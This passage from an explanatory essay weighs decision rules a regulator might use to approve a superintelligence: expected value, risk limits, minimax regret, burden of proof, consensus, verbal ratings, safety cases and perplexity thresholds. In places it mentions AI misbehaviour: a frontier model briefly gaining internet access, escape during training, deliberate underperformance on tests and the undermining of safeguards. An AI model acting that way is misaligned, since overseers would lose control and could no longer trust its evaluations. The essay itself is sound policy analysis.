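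If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, waiting a year prevents 400 million × *p* expected deaths but leads to 10 million others. Waiting is therefore better if *p* is above 2.5%. The number of expected deaths it prevents ranges from 400,000 at the bottom of the interval (0.1%) to 80 million at the top (20%).

A regulator that wants to maximise expected value has to reduce the interval to one number. It would wait if it used the ordinary midpoint, about 10%, but approve if it used the geometric midpoint, 1.4%, which is the same number of orders of magnitude from each end.

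The case for using 1.4% is weak. Even if every order of magnitude in the interval is equally likely, the high values raise the average probability to about 3.8%, so the regulator would still wait. If it considered only the two ends of the interval, it could justify approval by giving the upper end less than about 12% of the weight. People who distrust the concerned experts might well do that, but nothing in the interval supports that choice.

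Narayanan and Kapoor also object to expected value because counting everyone who might ever live as a victim of extinction makes the loss so large that even a minute probability outweighs every other concern. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely he is. The calculation here avoids that problem by counting only people alive today, but that choice favours approval.

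Instead of choosing a midpoint, the regulator could approve only if the highest credible probability were below the tolerable level. An upper estimate of 20% is 200,000 times a limit of one in a million, so the regulator would refuse approval. This rule protects the public if the pessimists are right. But it ignores the harm from waiting, so the regulator would give the same answer whether the delay led to no deaths or 60 million.

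An applicant might never meet such a limit. Consulting more experts can raise the upper end of the range but can't lower it, unless the regulator excludes someone. Even if every expert agreed on one in a million, the regulator would still have to allow for a flaw in their shared argument, and few people could claim that the chance of such a flaw was small enough. Some of the most informative evidence would also have to come from running a superintelligence, which the limit prevents.

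The rule can even prohibit every option. If the developer shows that refusal carries a risk too, such as a 0.1% chance that an engineered pandemic wipes out humanity because no superintelligence was there to stop it, refusal also exceeds the limit. The regulator would need some other rule to choose between approval and refusal.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a form of robustness, which means choosing a policy that works across the range of estimates. Waiting fails their test because it leads to more deaths than it prevents if the risk is 0.1%, and approval fails Englander's because it is worse than waiting if the risk is 20%. Other policies, such as protecting models from theft or giving outsiders better access to test them, might pass both tests and may be good ideas whatever the risk is, but the regulator would still have to decide on the application.

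Minimax regret, a less strict version of robustness, always gives an answer. The regulator works out how much worse each option could be than the best alternative, and picks the option for which that maximum is smaller. Approval could be 70 million expected lives worse than waiting, and waiting could be 9.6 million worse than approval, so the regulator waits. But when there are two options and the losses rise in proportion to the probability, this method always agrees with expected value at the ordinary midpoint of the probability range, so it implicitly relies on the choice of 10%.

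If the developer had the burden of proof, the regulator would refuse approval until the developer had shown that its system was safe enough. The regulator would not need its own estimate, and the company that expects to profit would pay for the evidence. An interval of 0.1% to 20% would mean that the developer had not yet made its case. If opponents had the burden, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose for restrictions, the same interval would lead to approval, because the opponents would not have made their case either.

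The result also depends on the standard of proof. Civil trials usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. A developer could meet that standard with a 20% chance of catastrophe, since safety would still be more likely. If the developer instead had to prove that the risk was below one in a million, the rule would be almost the same as a limit on the upper end, and just as hard to satisfy.

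The table shows the rules applied to the interval twice. The right-hand column covers the case where a superintelligence would prevent every death in the world, about 60 million a year. Waiting is then better only if *p* is above 15%.

| Rule | Waiting costs 10 million lives a year | Waiting costs 60 million lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 10% | Wait | Approve |
| Expected value at 1.4% | Approve | Approve |
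| Upper end below one in a million | Refuse | Refuse |
| Must be the better option at both ends | Neither option passes | Neither option passes |
| Minimax regret | Wait | Approve |
| Developer must prove a risk below one in a million | Refuse | Refuse |

A regulator who used expected value and started from a 10% risk would wait about 27 years for it to fall to 2.5%, provided that research removed a twentieth of the remaining risk each year. If research stalled sooner, waiting would no longer reduce the risk, and the regulator would have to compare approval with a permanent ban. If delay let a more reckless developer get there first, waiting could increase the risk, which would be a reason to approve sooner. The regulator therefore has to estimate what waiting would achieve, which may be as hard as estimating the risk itself.

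### Consensus and public support

Some proposals replace the probability with a condition that people could check more easily. The best known is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

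The Statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to build a superintelligence, but leaves each scientist to decide what "safely" means. One might accept a 1% risk in return for curing most diseases, while another would insist on one in a million. If both said yes, the regulator would have their agreement that the system could be built safely, but not on how much risk is acceptable.

How broad the consensus has to be also matters. Suppose 95% of scientists put the risk at one in a million and the other 5% put it at 20%. Most people would call that a broad consensus, but the average estimate is about 1%, or 10,000 times the majority's estimate. If the regulator required unanimity instead, a single dissenter could block the application, as one could under a limit on the upper end.

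Consensus still provides more information than a probability estimate alone, because scientists who began with opposing views would have to examine the evidence and change their minds to reach it. The forecasting projects of 2022 and 2023 mostly failed to bring this about. A consensus that included former critics would be a better sign than a low average from people who had always been optimistic. It could still be wrong if everyone in it shared a mistaken assumption.

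Public support indicates whether people are willing to take the risk, not how large it is. Such support partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a government justify itself to those it affects. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. But people need some idea of the risk to consent to it, and the public's estimates fell by a factor of about 600,000 when researchers changed the form of the question and added examples.

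OpenAI has since proposed similar conditions for AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company said in 2026 that nobody should pursue this kind of self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", though it too did not define "safely". It also said the decision must depend on people's ability to keep control and on informed democratic choices.

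### Ratings in words

Developers often describe risk in words instead of numbers. A system card, the safety document a company publishes with a new model, might rate the risk of misalignment as "low". A reader can't tell whether that means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, or whether the risk is low compared with other risks, earlier models or what the company had feared. The rating still rests on an unstated estimate, since somebody had to judge that the risk was low and not moderate.

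Words can describe risk well if a regulator defines them. For aircraft, the FAA ties "extremely improbable" to about 1 in a billion per flight hour, so an engineer who uses the phrase is making a claim that can be wrong. "Low" has no such definition for the risk from a superintelligence. A company could keep the same rating while the risk rose a hundredfold, and nobody outside could show that the company had broken a promise.

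Some labels describe what a system can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model's capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented new ones. Such abilities are easier to check because testers can look for them without estimating the chance of catastrophe. But the company must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and someone has to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

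The framework also shows how a developer can neglect a risk because nobody can measure it. OpenAI gave full "tracked" status to dangers that met five criteria, including measurability. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. Long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards did not yet meet the criteria, so OpenAI put them in a separate research category. All three could contribute to a loss of control. A regulator who could not measure a danger would have reason to demand more caution.

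### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

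OpenAI had apparently already begun writing safety cases before training runs likely to make its models significantly more capable. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said so earlier that month. He argued that older safety frameworks had focused too much on the release of finished models. This matters for a superintelligence because it could escape during training, before anyone had applied to release it.

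A safety case still requires someone to set a tolerable level of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Neither phrase specifies how much risk is acceptable, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the case succeeds.

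A good safety case shows the regulator where the estimate comes from. Reviewers can challenge each claim and revisit the argument when something goes wrong, which they can't do with a bare "one in a million" or a rating of "low". In the earlier example, a seven-part argument needed over 99% confidence in every part. This suggests that many honest safety cases would fail, which would also be useful for a regulator to know.

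OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, approval by senior leaders and an account of the remaining risks. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls them a good aspirational list but does not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known problems. He would also count any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it. This would give reviewers evidence long before an attempt succeeded.

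OpenAI soon had to make such a decision. In September it had halted training and testing of its most capable models after one of them briefly got limited internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that it resumed on 1 October after adding safeguards and cutting frontier training off from the internet. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI's own staff had judged the protections good enough, and outsiders then found weaknesses in them. This does not prove the company was wrong to resume, since it relied on more than one safeguard.

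OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the company's process in more detail. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it can reach. An internal advisory group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The post gives no level of risk at which they would have to refuse approval.

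### Limits on capability

The most recent proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), argues for limiting how intelligent a superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold.

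OpenAI wants to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, on geometric average, has a perplexity of 8. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called eight days earlier for developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

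Such thresholds have an advantage over a verbal rating, because outsiders could check whether a model had crossed one. They would also let developers move in small steps, so that each safety argument covered a system only slightly more capable than those already tested. But perplexity does not measure danger, because two models that predict text equally well could behave very differently after further training or with different tools. This is presumably one reason OpenAI wants to use other evaluations as well.

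The proposal gives no probability, and OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement. The regulator would still have to decide how much risk to accept at each threshold and across all thresholds combined.
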